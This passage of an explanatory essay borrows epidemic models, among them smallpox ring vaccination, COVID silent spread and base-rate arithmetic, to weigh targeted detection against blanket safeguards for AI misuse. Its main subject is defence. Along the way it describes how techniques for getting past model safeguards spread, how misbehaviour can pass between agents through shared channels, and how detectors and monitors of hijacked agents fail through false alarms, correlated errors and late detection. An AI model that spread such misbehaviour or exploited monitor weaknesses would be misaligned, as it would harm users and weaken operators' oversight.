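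| Response | Cases | Deaths | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate mass vaccination | 1,830 | 560 | 115 days |
| Tracing, then mass vaccination after 28 days | 15,570 | 4,680 | 165 days |
| Tracing only | 367,000 | 110,000 | 350 days |

The model assumed that each patient would infect three others and name half of their contacts, and that vaccination worked only within three days of exposure. Tracing fared badly partly because it can go only as fast as new cases appear, while mass vaccination can go as fast as supplies and staff allow. As cases multiplied in the model, 5,000 nurses fell behind and reached more and more contacts too late for the vaccine to work.

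Martin Meltzer, a health economist at the CDC, told CIDRAP News that the model's mathematics was sound, but he questioned two of its assumptions. He thought investigators would find more contacts than patients could name, because they would also ask where the patients had been. He also objected that the model placed all transmission in the three days before the rash. He said patients had historically caused less than 20% of their infections in the first three days.

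The second objection matters a great deal. If all transmission occurs before the rash, and doctors isolate patients only when it appears, θ is 1, isolation achieves nothing, and R stays at 3. If θ is 0.2 and isolation is 90% effective, the simple formula gives an R of 0.84, and the outbreak dies out even without tracing. Fraser and colleagues attributed most of the disagreement between their results and Kaplan's to unrealistically high values of θ.

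Even with a lower θ and R at 0.84, an attack that began with 1,000 cases would lead to about 6,250 in total, over three times as many as in Kaplan's mass vaccination scenario. Tracing would reduce that number, but R alone isn't enough to choose between the strategies, because when an outbreak starts large, a response that is certain to end it may still allow far more harm than a faster one.

The models that supported ring vaccination began with far fewer cases. *Ring Vaccination and Smallpox Control* (Kretzschmar, van den Hof and colleagues, 2004) models outbreaks that start with one patient and an R0 of 5.23. Isolation alone brought R down to 1.65, too high to contain the outbreak. Vaccinating contacts brought it to 0.67, and also monitoring them brought it to 0.53. With vaccination but no monitoring, an average of 15 people fell ill and five died. Outbreaks lasted 82 days on average, but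 one took 334 days. A delay of more than a day in diagnosis greatly reduced the chance of control unless staff also monitored the contacts.

These assumptions explain most of the difference between the three models:

| Model | Initial cases | Spread before the rash | Contacts found | Strategy favoured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan, Craft and Wein | 1,000 | All of it | 50% | Mass vaccination |
| Kretzschmar and colleagues | 1 | Negligible | 95% of close contacts, 50% of casual ones | Ring vaccination |
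| Porco and colleagues | 10 in most runs | Low in most runs | 95% in households, 80% at work or socially, no casual ones | Ring vaccination, with mass vaccination in reserve |

Replying to his critics in *Vaccination Policy in the Large and in the Small(pox!)*, Kaplan argues that deaths under tracing grow with the size of the population, while deaths under mass vaccination depend on how many people the attack infects. A model of 2,000 people therefore makes the two policies look closer than they would be in a city. He also criticises a model that assumed R would be 0.1 under ring vaccination, writing that it is "dangerous to evaluate a policy by assuming it works". That criticism does not apply to Kretzschmar or Porco, who calculated the effect of tracing from how quickly staff worked and how many contacts they found.

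His other argument compares the harm from each wrong choice. If tracing would have been enough, mass vaccination causes a few extra deaths, by his estimate no more than one per million people vaccinated. If mass vaccination was necessary, choosing tracing could be a disaster. He therefore recommended tracing only for someone extremely confident that the attack was small and R0 low. This argument is persuasive when the uniform safeguard imposes little burden and the possible outbreak is very large, but it would not justify a burdensome safeguard against a limited harm.

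A later British model supported vaccinating the area around an outbreak in some cases, a policy between vaccinating only traced contacts and vaccinating the whole country. In *Contingency planning for a deliberate release of smallpox in Great Britain*, House, Hall and colleagues (2010) modelled a release that infected ten people. Their main assumptions match the first worked example: an R0 of 5, a tenth of spread before the rash and 90% successful isolation. Vaccinating the surrounding area as well as traced contacts saved lives in the model if fewer than about two million people lived there. In larger areas, the vaccine would kill more people than the wider vaccination saved. Vaccinating the whole country became the best choice when they raised R0 to 7, assumed that about a fifth of spread happened before the rash and made social groups more tightly knit. By the simple formula, isolation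 alone would then leave R at about 2.

### How silent spread defeated isolation of COVID-19

The SARS epidemic of 2002–04 killed about 800 people before health services contained it. COVID-19, caused by a related virus, has killed millions, although early estimates did not suggest it was more contagious. In *Quantifying SARS-CoV-2 transmission suggests epidemic control with digital contact tracing*, Ferretti, Wymant and colleagues (2020) estimated its R0 at 2.0, the bottom of the range that Fraser and colleagues gave for SARS in Hong Kong.

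The large difference was in θ, which they estimated at 0.62, compared with less than 0.11 for SARS. On average, each infected person passed the virus to 0.9 others before having symptoms and to 0.8 afterwards. The rest of the spread came from contaminated surroundings and from people who never had symptoms. With θ at 0.62, isolating everyone the moment they had symptoms would leave R at about 1.2, and 90% effective isolation would leave it at about 1.3. The plausible range for θ was wide, from 0.50 to 0.92, but even at 0.50 perfect isolation would only just bring R to 1.

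Thompson, Lovell-Read and Obolski (2020) found in *Time from Symptom Onset to Hospitalisation of Coronavirus Disease 2019 (COVID-19) Cases* that the average time from first symptoms to hospital fell from about 6.5 days in early January 2020 to about two days by 22 January. That improvement could bring R below 1 only if the share of transmission from people with few or no symptoms had initially been less than 27% for an R0 of 2, or less than 3% for an R0 of 3.

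Their analysis also shows why θ can mislead when measured after a response has begun. Suppose 10% of transmission is silent at first, and health services then halve the time that patients with symptoms spend in the community. The silent share rises to 18%, although silent spread has not increased. A rising θ can therefore be a sign that isolation is working, and is bad news only if new cases also remain numerous.

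Contact tracing could in principle have closed the gap. According to *Combatting SARS-CoV-2 With Digital Contact Tracing and Notification*, if health services identify a share x of infections and trace a share y of the contacts in time, R falls by the fraction x × y. Halving an R0 of 2 would require identifying about 71% of infections and tracing about 71% of their contacts. If both shares were 50%, R would fall only to 1.5. Tracers also had little time, because Ferretti and colleagues estimated that the average gap between one infection and the next was only five days. The systematic review *Comparative effectiveness of contact tracing interventions* includes a model in which tracing succeeded without other measures, but staff had to trace 90% of contacts within half a day and quarantine them with 90% effectiveness.

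It is still unclear how much tracing achieved. *Effectiveness of non-pharmaceutical interventions as implemented in the UK*, a rapid review, found the British evidence inconclusive. All 12 modelling studies found a modest benefit if tracing was well run and people complied, but the review found the only study of real events inconsistent with them. *Effectiveness of testing, contact tracing and isolation interventions among the general population* includes a study of 313 Chinese cities, in which those with stricter tracing had fewer new cases. This is only a correlation, and the stricter cities may also have taken other precautions. Many governments eventually asked everyone to stay at home, a uniform safeguard that had to block at least half of all spread.

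### Deciding what counts as control

*Infectious disease outbreak controllability* (Thompson, Bansal and colleagues, 2026), a review by modellers who had advised governments in several countries, cautions that R0 and θ are only a rule of thumb. It notes that "under control" can mean that transmission in an area has stopped, that R is below 1, or that severe cases stay below a tolerable number. During the mpox outbreak of 2022–23, the British government aimed for an R below 1 because it thought local elimination was impossible in the time available.

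An operator of AI systems faces the same choice. Slow growth between occasional crackdowns may be acceptable if the goal is to keep spam at a tolerable level. But if one theft of a model's weights would be a catastrophe, even an R of zero is not enough, because the first theft does the damage.

The review also stresses that averages conceal large differences between cases. For many diseases, a small share of patients cause most new infections, so finding them prevents far more spread than finding typical patients. Tracing back to the person or event that infected a known patient can help find them. In AI misuse, the equivalent would be to look for whoever supplied a technique or a batch of stolen keys before tracing each person who used it.

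### What spreads in AI

*Misuse techniques* spread between people. Someone finds a way to get past a model's safeguards and tells others, so R is the average number of people who learn to use the technique from each user. Banning an account does little to reduce R, because the banned person still knows the technique. A single public post can also reach thousands of readers whom the provider cannot list. But providers have an advantage over doctors because they can protect every copy of a model almost at once. After the US restrictions, Anthropic added a classifier to Fable 5 that blocked one reported technique for every user. This kind of response combines targeted detection of the technique with a uniform safeguard.

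Agents can pass information to one another through messages, shared files or a common message board. Most of this is ordinary cooperation, but misbehavior becomes contagious if the text that causes it in one agent also leads that agent to write similar text where others will read it. The operator may be able to tell from logs exactly which agents read the text, so tracing can be far more complete than it is for disease. But an agent may read and reply within seconds, so if the operator waits for a person to review each alert, all the agents on a shared channel may already have read the text. Shutting the channel is then more promising than stopping agents one by one. The operator also has to remove the text from files and stored memories, or a restarted agent may read it again.

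*Self-spreading programs*, or worms, copy themselves from computer to computer without human help. The Slammer worm of January 2003 initially doubled its number of infected machines about every 8.5 seconds and reached most vulnerable ones within ten minutes, too fast for any investigator to trace its contacts. Network operators slowed it by blocking the type of traffic it used, regardless of the sender. A patch that prevented infection had been available for six months, and it worked on every machine because Slammer relied on a single flaw. A worm that used an AI model to look for weaknesses could attack different machines through different flaws, so no single patch would stop it. A company could cut off the worm's access if it depended on that company's model, but nobody could do so if it ran on a model that anyone can download.

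*Model weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model, are files that people can copy perfectly. In March 2023, about a week after Meta announced its LLaMA model for approved researchers, someone posted the weights publicly. Meta asked websites to remove them, but copies kept circulating. Anyone who downloads such a file can pass it on without the developer's knowledge, so nearly all further spread is silent. The developer also has no equivalent of vaccination after exposure, because it cannot alter or recall a copy on someone else's computer. Almost all protection therefore has to come before the first theft, and the reproduction number is useful mainly for showing that containment afterwards will probably fail.

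### Cases that do not spread

Many AI incidents do not cause others. If people who have never met each decide to use a model for fraud, banning one does not stop the others. The number of incidents then depends on how much the model is used and how often a use goes wrong. At one incident per 100,000 sessions, a million sessions produce about ten incidents, even though R is zero. A low R is not reassuring here because it does not measure either of those factors.

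A shared defect is harder to recognise because its cases can look like an outbreak. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike distributed a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Computers in airlines, hospitals and banks around the world failed at nearly the same time, but none had infected another, so repairing one did not help the rest.

Suppose a company runs 1,000 copies of an agent, and a defect gives each copy a 0.1% chance of a serious failure each day, for an average of one failure a day. If the company permanently stops every copy that fails, about 970 are still running after 30 days, and they produce about 0.97 failures a day. A month of flawless containment has reduced the failure rate by 3%, whereas a correction that halves every copy's chance of failure reduces it by 50% at once.

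Someone who wrongly treated these failures as an outbreak would see about one new case for each earlier one and might conclude that R was close to 1. If the company doubled the number of copies, the ratio would briefly rise to 2, as it could in a growing epidemic. Dividing the failures by exposure would show that the failure rate had not changed.

Uniform safeguards also work differently when cases do not spread. In an outbreak with an R0 of 5, a safeguard that blocks half of the spread lowers R to 2.5, and cases keep multiplying because R is still above 1. If the failures come from a shared defect instead, preventing half of them halves the harm, with no such threshold to reach. Finding individual cases is still useful because investigating one failure well may reveal what the company needs to correct in every copy.

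### Faster attacks leave less time

AI can also make containment harder by speeding up attacks that were already possible. If a theft is completed within hours, as the one by ShinyHunters was, a response that takes a day can limit later damage but cannot prevent the theft.

The formula shows that a faster attacker can make containment fail even if nothing else changes. Suppose each stolen key would let an attacker steal three more, at an even pace over 48 hours. A security team takes eight hours to revoke a key and always succeeds. One sixth of the spread takes place before the team acts, so R is 0.5 and the thefts die out. Now suppose the attacker uses AI to do the same work in 12 hours. Two thirds of the spread takes place before the team acts, so R is 2 and the thefts double with each round. To bring R below 1 again, the team would have to revoke each key in less than four hours.

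Automatic responses can save that time, but they leave less chance to check whether an alert is genuine. An operator can reduce the harm from false alarms by automating steps that are easy to undo, such as suspending a key for an hour, and leaving permanent bans to people. If attacks become too fast even for automatic responses, the remaining options are to give each key less access or make keys harder to steal, both of which affect everyone.

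### A short test

Someone considering a targeted strategy can work through these steps with the first few dozen cases:

1. **Check whether cases cause one another.** Look for a message, file, person or stolen credential that connects them. If unconnected copies fail in the same way, and a fresh copy fails in the same conditions, suspect a shared defect and correct every copy.
2. **Estimate R0 from early growth.** Divide the average time between a case and the cases it causes by the time in which cases double. Multiply by 0.69 and add 1. If cases double every five days and the average gap is four days, R0 is about 1.6. Allow for any change in exposure or in how hard people are searching.
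3. **Estimate θ from linked cases.** Among pairs in which one case clearly led to another, count how often this happened before anyone could have recognised the first. Well-hidden cases are less likely to appear in such pairs, so the true figure is probably higher.
4. **Add the delay.** Count everything that spreads before containment takes effect as silent, including any time that alerts spend waiting for review.
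5. **Calculate R with pessimistic figures as well as the best estimates.** Suppose 12 of 40 linked cases spread silently. The best estimate of θ is 0.3, but with so few cases it could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.16 to 0.44. If R0 is 2.5 and e is 0.9, the best estimate of R is 0.93, but the range runs from 0.61 to 1.24. The evidence would not yet show that containment can work.

Once containment is under way, the following measurements give early warning that it is losing:

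- **New cases per earlier case.** The ratio stays above 1 after the initial search has found the backlog of old cases.
- **Cases with no known source.** Their share stays high or grows, which means that investigators are missing whole chains of spread.
- **Time to containment.** It is longer than the time a typical case takes to cause another.
- **Unchecked links.** The queue grows from week to week, so each new case gets a later response than the last.
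- **Cases among known contacts.** Many people or systems that investigators had already listed go on to cause further cases before anyone acts.

Kretzschmar and colleagues advised that any plan for ring vaccination should state in advance when to switch to mass vaccination. In Kaplan's model, switching after 28 days led to 4,120 more deaths than mass vaccination from the start. An operator can plan its own switch before an incident by setting a limit for each measurement, deciding which uniform safeguard to apply if the limit is passed, and giving a named person the authority to apply it.

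## Compare the cost of targeting with the cost of protecting everyone

Even when containment can keep up with the spread, targeting may cost more than it saves. Harmful uses of AI are usually so rare that a good detector still flags far more harmless uses than harmful ones, and staff then have to sort through everything it flags. A blanket safeguard avoids that work but adds a small burden to every use.

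### Rare events and false alarms

Suppose a company receives 1 billion requests, of which one in a million is harmful. It screens them with a detector with 90% sensitivity and a 0.1% false-positive rate. The detector catches 900 of the 1,000 harmful requests, but it also flags about 1 million harmless ones, so only about one flag in 1,100 is correct.

The share of flags that are correct is the detector's *precision*. If p is the harm rate, the share of uses that are harmful, then:

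Precision = (p × sensitivity) / [p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × false-positive rate]

When harm is this rare, the false-positive rate matters far more than sensitivity. Raising sensitivity to 100% would add only 100 correct flags, while lowering the false-positive rate to 0.01% would remove 900,000 false ones.

Judging a detector without considering p is the *base-rate fallacy*. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, considered a small computer network with a million log records and two intrusions a day, each leaving traces in ten records. Even if a detector caught every intrusion, its false-positive rate would have to be about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of alarms to be real. At 1 in 1,000, only about 2% would be real. Axelsson took research on power stations, paper mills and ships to suggest that most operators lose faith in an alarm when half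 its warnings are false. Low precision can therefore also cause staff to miss real attacks, because they stop looking at the alerts.

Detectors for AI agents can also raise far more false alerts than true ones when attacks are rare. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, tested detectors that read the record of an agent's tool calls for signs that an attacker has taken control. One detector scored 0.879 on a common measure of how well it ranks attacks above harmless sessions, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. If 2% of sessions were attacks, it would still raise about 12 false alerts for each true one. In the eleven published evaluations that they audited, attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the mixed test sets, so precision in those tests, the share of alerts that are correct, is a poor guide to precision in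 ordinary use. The same detector's precision also fell from 11.7% if the harmless sessions were all ordinary to 3.9% if they were all deliberately difficult.

AI systems that check citations in research papers do no better. According to *HALLMARK* (2026), if 2% of entries were bad, about 24 of every 25 that GPT-5.1 flagged would be false alarms. Both examples assume a harm rate of 2%, which is 20,000 times one in a million.

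False positives can also distort the estimate of p. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) covers using language models to label samples of content. If p is one in a million and the model wrongly flags one harmless item in 1,000, the measured rate will be about 1,000 times too high. A company can subtract the false positives it expects, but it has to know their rate very precisely. If it believes the rate is 0.099% when it is really 0.1%, the remaining error is ten times p. For harms this rare, people need to examine the flagged items before anyone relies on the estimate.

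Screening only where harm is more common can improve precision. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) recommends considering checks only at high-value decisions, such as large transfers. Suppose 1% of the company's requests involve a sensitive tool, and these include 80% of the harmful ones. Screening only those 10 million requests would produce 720 correct flags and about 10,000 mistaken ones. Compared with screening everything, the company would miss 180 more harmful requests but have 99% fewer false alarms.

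### Why a second check may not help

The company could instead run a second, equally accurate check on every flagged request. If the two checks make their mistakes independently, about 810 correct flags and 1,000 mistaken ones remain, and precision rises from 0.09% to 45%.

Independence means that a harmless request flagged by the first check is no more likely than any other harmless request to be flagged by the second. This is often untrue. For example, both checks may flag a security worker's request for attack code to test a network, and for the same reason. If the second check repeats 10% of the first one's false alarms, 100,000 remain and precision is only 0.8%. A correlation of about 0.1 between the false alarms is enough to produce that result, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that the two checks make identical mistakes.

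Correlations between AI models can be much higher. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by models from three companies on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. For human forecasters, the figure is typically 0.1 to 0.3. The figure for two safety classifiers could differ, because screening requests is a different task from forecasting, but the result shows that using different suppliers doesn't guarantee independent errors.

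Better models may make the problem worse. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that on one dataset, when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models gave the same wrong answer more often, even when different companies had made them. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) cites earlier research that found models were worse at overseeing each other when they had more errors in common.

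Adding many more models doesn't necessarily help either. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but the others often outvoted it by choosing the same wrong answer.

A second check is more likely to be independent of the first if it uses different evidence, such as what the account does next instead of the wording of the request. The company can test for independence by running the second check on harmless requests that the first one wrongly flagged. If the company uses ordinary traffic instead, it will learn almost nothing about whether the two checks make the same errors.

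### The gain per use

To compare the two strategies, a company can estimate how much each would gain per use, relative to doing nothing:

- **Blanket gain** = pHv − b
- **Targeted gain** = pHqd − s − k × (share flagged)

The figures in this table are invented. They assume two independent checks on 1 billion requests, as above.

| Symbol | Meaning | Invented figure |
|---|---|---|
| p | Harm rate: share of uses that are harmful | 1 in 1,000,000 |
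| H | Harm per incident | $10,000 |
| v | Share of harm that the blanket safeguard prevents | 0.9 |
| b | Burden of the blanket safeguard per use | To be compared |
| q | Sensitivity of the two checks together | 0.81 |
| d | Share of the harm still avoidable at detection | 0.5 |
| s | Monitoring cost per use | $0.001 |
| k | Cost per investigation | $100 |

Without either strategy, the expected harm is pH, or 1 cent per use. The blanket safeguard prevents 0.9 cents of it, so its gain is 0.9 cents minus b.

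Targeting prevents 1 cent × 0.81 × 0.5, or 0.405 cents, of loss per use. Monitoring costs 0.1 cents per use, and investigating the 1,810 requests flagged per billion adds about 0.018 cents. The net gain from targeting is therefore about 0.29 cents per use, or $2.9 million over a billion uses.

The blanket safeguard is better than targeting only if b is below about 0.6 cents. Suppose its only burden is that it wrongly refuses some harmless requests, and each refusal costs the user $2. If it refuses one request in 1,000, b is 0.2 cents and the blanket safeguard is better. If it refuses one in 200, b is 1 cent and targeting is better. Real safeguards also use computing power and can slow responses, which adds to b.

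The next table changes one assumption at a time. If targeting loses money, the blanket safeguard only has to be better than doing nothing, which it is when b is below 0.9 cents.

| Change | Targeted gain per use | Blanket safeguard is best if b is below |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.29 cents | 0.61 cents |
| Harm per incident is $100,000 | 3.93 cents | 5.07 cents |
| Second check repeats 10% of the false alarms | −0.70 cents | 0.90 cents |
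| No second check | −9.66 cents | 0.90 cents |
| Only 10% of harm is avoidable at detection | −0.04 cents | 0.90 cents |

Without a second check, the company would spend $100 million on investigations to prevent $4.5 million of harm. With a second check, it would still lose money if that check repeated more than about 3% of the first check's false alarms. Measuring how often the two checks raise the same false alarms is therefore worthwhile before hiring investigators.

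A cheaper response can make a single check worthwhile. If the company asks a flagged user to confirm their identity instead of opening an investigation, and this prevents as much harm, targeting saves more than it costs as long as each response costs less than about $3.50, including the inconvenience to the user. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* similarly argues that more false alarms may be acceptable when each one leads only to a phone call to confirm a large transfer than when it cuts off an ordinary call.

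As harm per incident rises, the fixed costs matter less, and the comparison depends more on whether the blanket safeguard prevents a larger share of harm (v) than targeting does (q × d). Here the safeguard prevents 90% and targeting about 40%, so more serious harm justifies a more burdensome safeguard. Where targeting prevents more harm than the available safeguard, more serious harm favours targeting instead.

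A company can use both strategies, but it should not add their gains, because they prevent some of the same harm. Once the blanket safeguard has prevented 90% of harm, the same targeted system prevents only another 0.04 cents of harm per use and costs about 0.11 cents. The targeted system might still be worth running to discover new attacks or check that the safeguard works, but the formula does not include those benefits.

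### When detection comes too late

The comparison depends heavily on d, which falls as harm becomes faster or harder to reverse. If d is 0.1, targeting prevents only 0.081 cents of harm per use and costs 0.118 cents. The company would do better to stop monitoring, even though its detectors find 81% of cases. With the other figures unchanged, targeting loses money whenever d is below about 0.15. If all the harm is done before detection, better sensitivity cannot help.

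Published detection rates can include attacks that were caught too late to prevent harm. Abbasi and colleagues scored each agent session after it had finished, so any hijacking their detectors found had already succeeded. If the attacker's goal was to delete a backup, the alert might help the owner stop later attacks but would not restore the backup.

Precision also trades off against d. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* notes that acting on every alert is costly because of false alarms, but a detector is useless if staff ignore it. It proposes "waiting-time" policies instead. Waiting for a second suspicious act before responding could clear many innocent users, but any harm continues in the meantime. In the example, if waiting lowered d from 0.5 to 0.25, the company would lose another 0.2 cents per use, about 11 times what it spends on investigations. Waiting makes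 sense mainly for harms that build up slowly, such as spam.

### Many people at low risk

So far p has been the same for every use, but some users are more likely than others to cause harm. Geoffrey Rose, a British epidemiologist, examined the equivalent problem in disease prevention in 1985. In a *high-risk strategy*, doctors identify the people most likely to fall ill and protect them. In a *population strategy*, governments or health services reduce everyone's risk, usually by a small amount. Stephen John's *Revisiting the paradox of preventive medicine* gives minimum alcohol prices and routine prescription of statins as examples of population strategies.

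Rose argued that population strategies often prevent more disease because a large number of people at low risk can produce more cases than a small number at high risk. Suppose 10,000 people each have a 1 in 1,000 risk, and another 9.99 million each have a 1 in 100,000 risk. The first group produces 10 cases and the second about 100. Protecting everyone in the first group perfectly would prevent about 9% of all cases, slightly fewer than a safeguard that cut everyone's risk by 10%.

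Down's syndrome was one of Rose's examples. The risk rises steeply with the mother's age, but mothers under 30 had about half of the affected babies because they had 78% of all births. Mothers aged 40 or over had only 13% of the affected babies. *How many future dementia cases would be missed* (Walsh, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) found the same pattern over 29 years. Most dementia cases arose among people at normal risk, and most people at high risk did not develop dementia.

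The drawback of protecting everyone is that a measure can greatly benefit a population while offering little to each person who takes part, which Rose called the *prevention paradox*. In the example, a safeguard that removed all risk would still make no difference to 99,999 of every 100,000 people in the larger group, so they have little reason to put up with it. The paradox is stronger for AI misuse, because a user whose harmless request is refused usually gains nothing. Any benefit goes to potential victims, who may not use the product.

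One reply to Rose is that risk is sometimes highly concentrated. Marmot (2001), in *Economic and social determinants of disease*, reports that smokers accounted for 95% of lung cancer deaths in a study of British civil servants, so a programme limited to smokers could have reached nearly everyone who died of the disease. But most smokers do not die of lung cancer, so a group can contain most future cases even when nobody can tell which members they will be. *Gains in life expectancy in the Australian population* concludes that the best strategy depends on the disease, how its risk factors are distributed and whether the intervention is likely to reduce them.

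Another reply is Rose's warning that even a small risk from a preventive measure can outweigh its benefit when most people were never going to fall ill. In one trial, a cholesterol-lowering drug seems to have killed more people than it saved, although its fatal complications affected only about 1 in 1,000 people a year. *Combating Disease Mongering* (2006) argues that Rose's followers remembered his case for treating whole populations but forgot this warning.

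The cost formula helps reconcile these arguments. Suppose each case causes $10,000 of harm and a safeguard prevents 90% of it. The safeguard is then worth $9 for each person in the high-risk group and 9 cents for each person outside it. If it costs $1 per person, the health service should give it only to the high-risk group, provided it can identify that group cheaply. If it costs 1 cent per person, the health service should give it to everyone. We can use Rose's argument to predict where the remaining cases will occur, but not to decide whether preventing them is worth the burden.

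Fairness might still justify protecting the high-risk group first. A person with a 1 in 1,000 risk has a stronger claim to help than someone with a 1 in 100,000 risk, even when a population strategy would prevent more cases overall. This reasoning doesn't apply well to misuse, because the high-risk people are the likely offenders and the safeguard restricts them.

Rose also distinguished the causes of individual cases from the causes of a population's overall rate. Marmot explains that if everyone had smoked the same amount, comparing people within that population would not identify smoking as a cause of lung cancer. Similarly, investigators who compare copies of an AI model that failed with copies that did not may find what triggered the failures but miss a flaw that every copy has. To find that flaw, they would need to compare the model with a different version or a different model.

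### How to divide a limited number of checks

A company that can examine only a few accounts closely has to decide which ones. Checking accounts in proportion to suspicion, so that an account that is twice as suspicious gets twice as many checks, is sometimes no better than ignoring suspicion altogether. *Strong profiling is not mathematically optimal for discovering rare malfeasors* (Press, 2009) showed this for a search for a single offender by random checks, such as those at airports.

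Let a be the probability that a particular account belongs to the offender, and w the share of checks that fall on it. If it is the offender's account, finding it takes 1/w checks on average. The average for the whole search is therefore the sum of a/w over all accounts. With N accounts:

- **Uniform checks.** Each account gets a share of 1/N. The terms are a × N, and since the probabilities add up to 1, the sum is N.
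- **Checks in proportion to suspicion.** Here w equals a, so each of the N terms is 1, and the sum is again N.
- **Checks in proportion to the square root of suspicion.** The sum is the square of the total of all the square roots, which is the lowest possible value.

*To Catch Terrorists, Think Quantum Mechanically?*, a blog post about the result, derives the square-root rule with calculus. The search is shortest when a/w² is the same for every account, where a is how suspicious the account is and w is its share of the checks, because moving a few checks from one account to another then no longer shortens the search. An account that is nine times as suspicious as another should therefore get three times as many checks.

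Suppose one of 1,000 accounts belongs to an offender, and ten of them carry half the probability. Each of the ten has a 5% chance of being the offender's, and each of the other 990 has a chance of about 0.05%. The average numbers of checks are:

| Method | Share of checks on the ten | Checks if the offender is one of the ten | Checks if the offender is one of the 990 | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
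| Uniform | 1% | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| In proportion to suspicion | 50% | 20 | 1,980 | 1,000 |
| Square root | 9% | 110 | 1,090 | 600 |

Checking people in proportion to how suspicious they are finds the offender quickly half of the time. The rest of the time, half of all checks go to the same ten innocent people.

The square-root rule is also safer if the suspicions are wrong. If the ten accounts are no more likely than the others to belong to the offender, the rule needs about 1,080 checks instead of 1,000, while checking in proportion to suspicion needs about 1,960.

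These results assume that checks are random and have no memory, so an inspector may check the same person many times. A company that keeps a list and checks each account once needs only about 256 checks on average if it starts with the ten suspicious accounts, and about 500 if it checks in random order. Both are fewer than the best method without memory needs. So Press's result is not a reason for an AI company to ignore suspicion when it works through a queue of accounts.

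Remembering which accounts were checked helps less when old results become unreliable. A thief may take over an account that was harmless last week, and a banned offender may open a new one. A check can also miss the offender. In the preprint of Press's paper, square-root checking then comes closer to the best possible ordered search, because the ordered search also has to repeat checks. A company could check its most suspicious accounts first while reserving some checks for randomly chosen ones. The random checks would also show whether its suspicions were accurate.

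Without random checks, targeting can produce results that seem to justify it. UT Austin's *Racial Profiling to Limit Terror Attacks Is Fundamentally Flawed* (2010) gives Press's example of police who stop drivers named Patrick more often than others. They will find more drunk Patricks simply because they test more of them, and may then decide to stop even more. Dividing the number of offenders found by the number of people checked avoids that error. Press recommends uniform checks over any profiling because they are simple, deter offenders and do not depend on accurate suspicions.

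### Costs the formula leaves out

The monitoring cost, s, covers computers and staff but not the loss of privacy. Some users may avoid asking about an illness or a legal problem if they think an employee could read their questions. In the worked example, a loss of privacy valued at 0.29 cents per use would cancel the gain from targeting. Screening every request as part of a blanket safeguard also reduces privacy, but limiting what all agents can access does not. A money value for privacy is at best a rough guide, since some people would object to surveillance however much they were paid. Deleting data sooner reduces the intrusion but can make slow attacks harder to spot.

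The comparison also omits the harm of wrongful bans, because k covers only the investigation. After two independent checks, only one harmless request in a million is still flagged, but 55% of the flags are wrong. If each flag came from a different user and the company banned them all automatically, most of the people it banned would be innocent. A limit on the false-positive rate alone would not prevent this. The company also needs to limit the share of bans that are wrong, which requires evidence beyond the original flags.

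Even a formula that counted these losses might undervalue them. Suppose investigators mistakenly confirm 50 of the 1,000 false flags, and each ban costs its victim $2,000. The total is $100,000, or 0.01 cents per use, which is too little to change the choice of strategy. But the loss is still serious for a person who can no longer use the tools they need for work. Criminal courts face a similar problem. *Shifting decision thresholds can undermine the probative value and legal utility of forensic pattern-matching evidence* discusses the legal scholar E. K. Cheng's view that courts should convict as many guilty people as they can while keeping the probability of a false conviction acceptably low, rather than simply seek the best overall balance of errors. An AI company could likewise set a maximum rate of wrongful bans, then choose the most effective strategy that stays within it.

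Several companies may also make the same mistake about the same person. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which up to 20 firms used language models to rank real CVs, and each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants. With 20 firms, about 20% of applicants got no interview. If the firms had ranked people at random, only about 0.3% would have got none. Some of the 20% may have been poor candidates, but the same effect could lead several AI providers to ban the same innocent user. An appeal to a person who sees new evidence is more useful here than a second opinion from a similar model.

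Burdens may also fall more heavily on some groups than others. Suppose a detector's false-positive rate is five times as high for people who write in a language it handles badly as for everyone else. If they make 10% of the harmless requests, they receive about 36% of the false flags. The overall rate would not show this, so a company has to measure each group separately.

More precise targeting can reduce such burdens. *Measuring disparate impact in human and machine decisions* discusses police searches for weapons in which officers frisked even the lowest-risk people more than 40% of the time. If officers had frisked only people likely to be carrying a weapon, they would have found almost as many weapons while frisking far fewer people, including far fewer from minorities. This is consistent with Press, who considered repeated random checks for one rare offender, because the police were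 looking for many people with weapons and could judge each encounter separately.

Blanket safeguards can also burden people unequally, because b is an average. Suppose a safeguard against hacking has no effect on 99% of uses but costs security workers 50 cents on each of the other 1%. The average burden is 0.5 cents per use, below the 0.6 cents at which targeting becomes better, so the blanket safeguard is the better choice under the formula even though security workers bear the whole cost. Exempting vetted security workers would remove most of that burden, but checking applicants costs money and may exclude independent researchers who have no employer to vouch for them.

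## Build detection that finds enough of the cases

How many cases a team needs to find depends on its goal. In the cost example, the two checks would pay for themselves if together they caught a little under a quarter of harmful requests, but isolation has to prevent about 89% of recognisable spread to contain a disease with an R0 of 5 and a θ of 0.1. One detection method will rarely be enough for a target that high. Anthropic relied on both automated safeguards and human investigators to find the 832 accounts in its study of cyber misuse, then used the findings to improve its classifiers.

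### Six ways to find cases

Classifiers have the widest reach because they can screen every request. They are the fastest method because they can stop a request before the model answers it. They work best on the kinds of misuse their designers anticipated, and are more likely to miss a new kind of misuse or a harmful task in which each request looks innocent.

A classifier can also fail without anyone noticing. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed a classifier gap that it had overlooked for eleven months and revised its rating of the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapons, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an ai.rud.is blog post about the company's risk assessment. An operator can find such gaps sooner by testing every route to the model daily with a few requests that should trigger the classifier.

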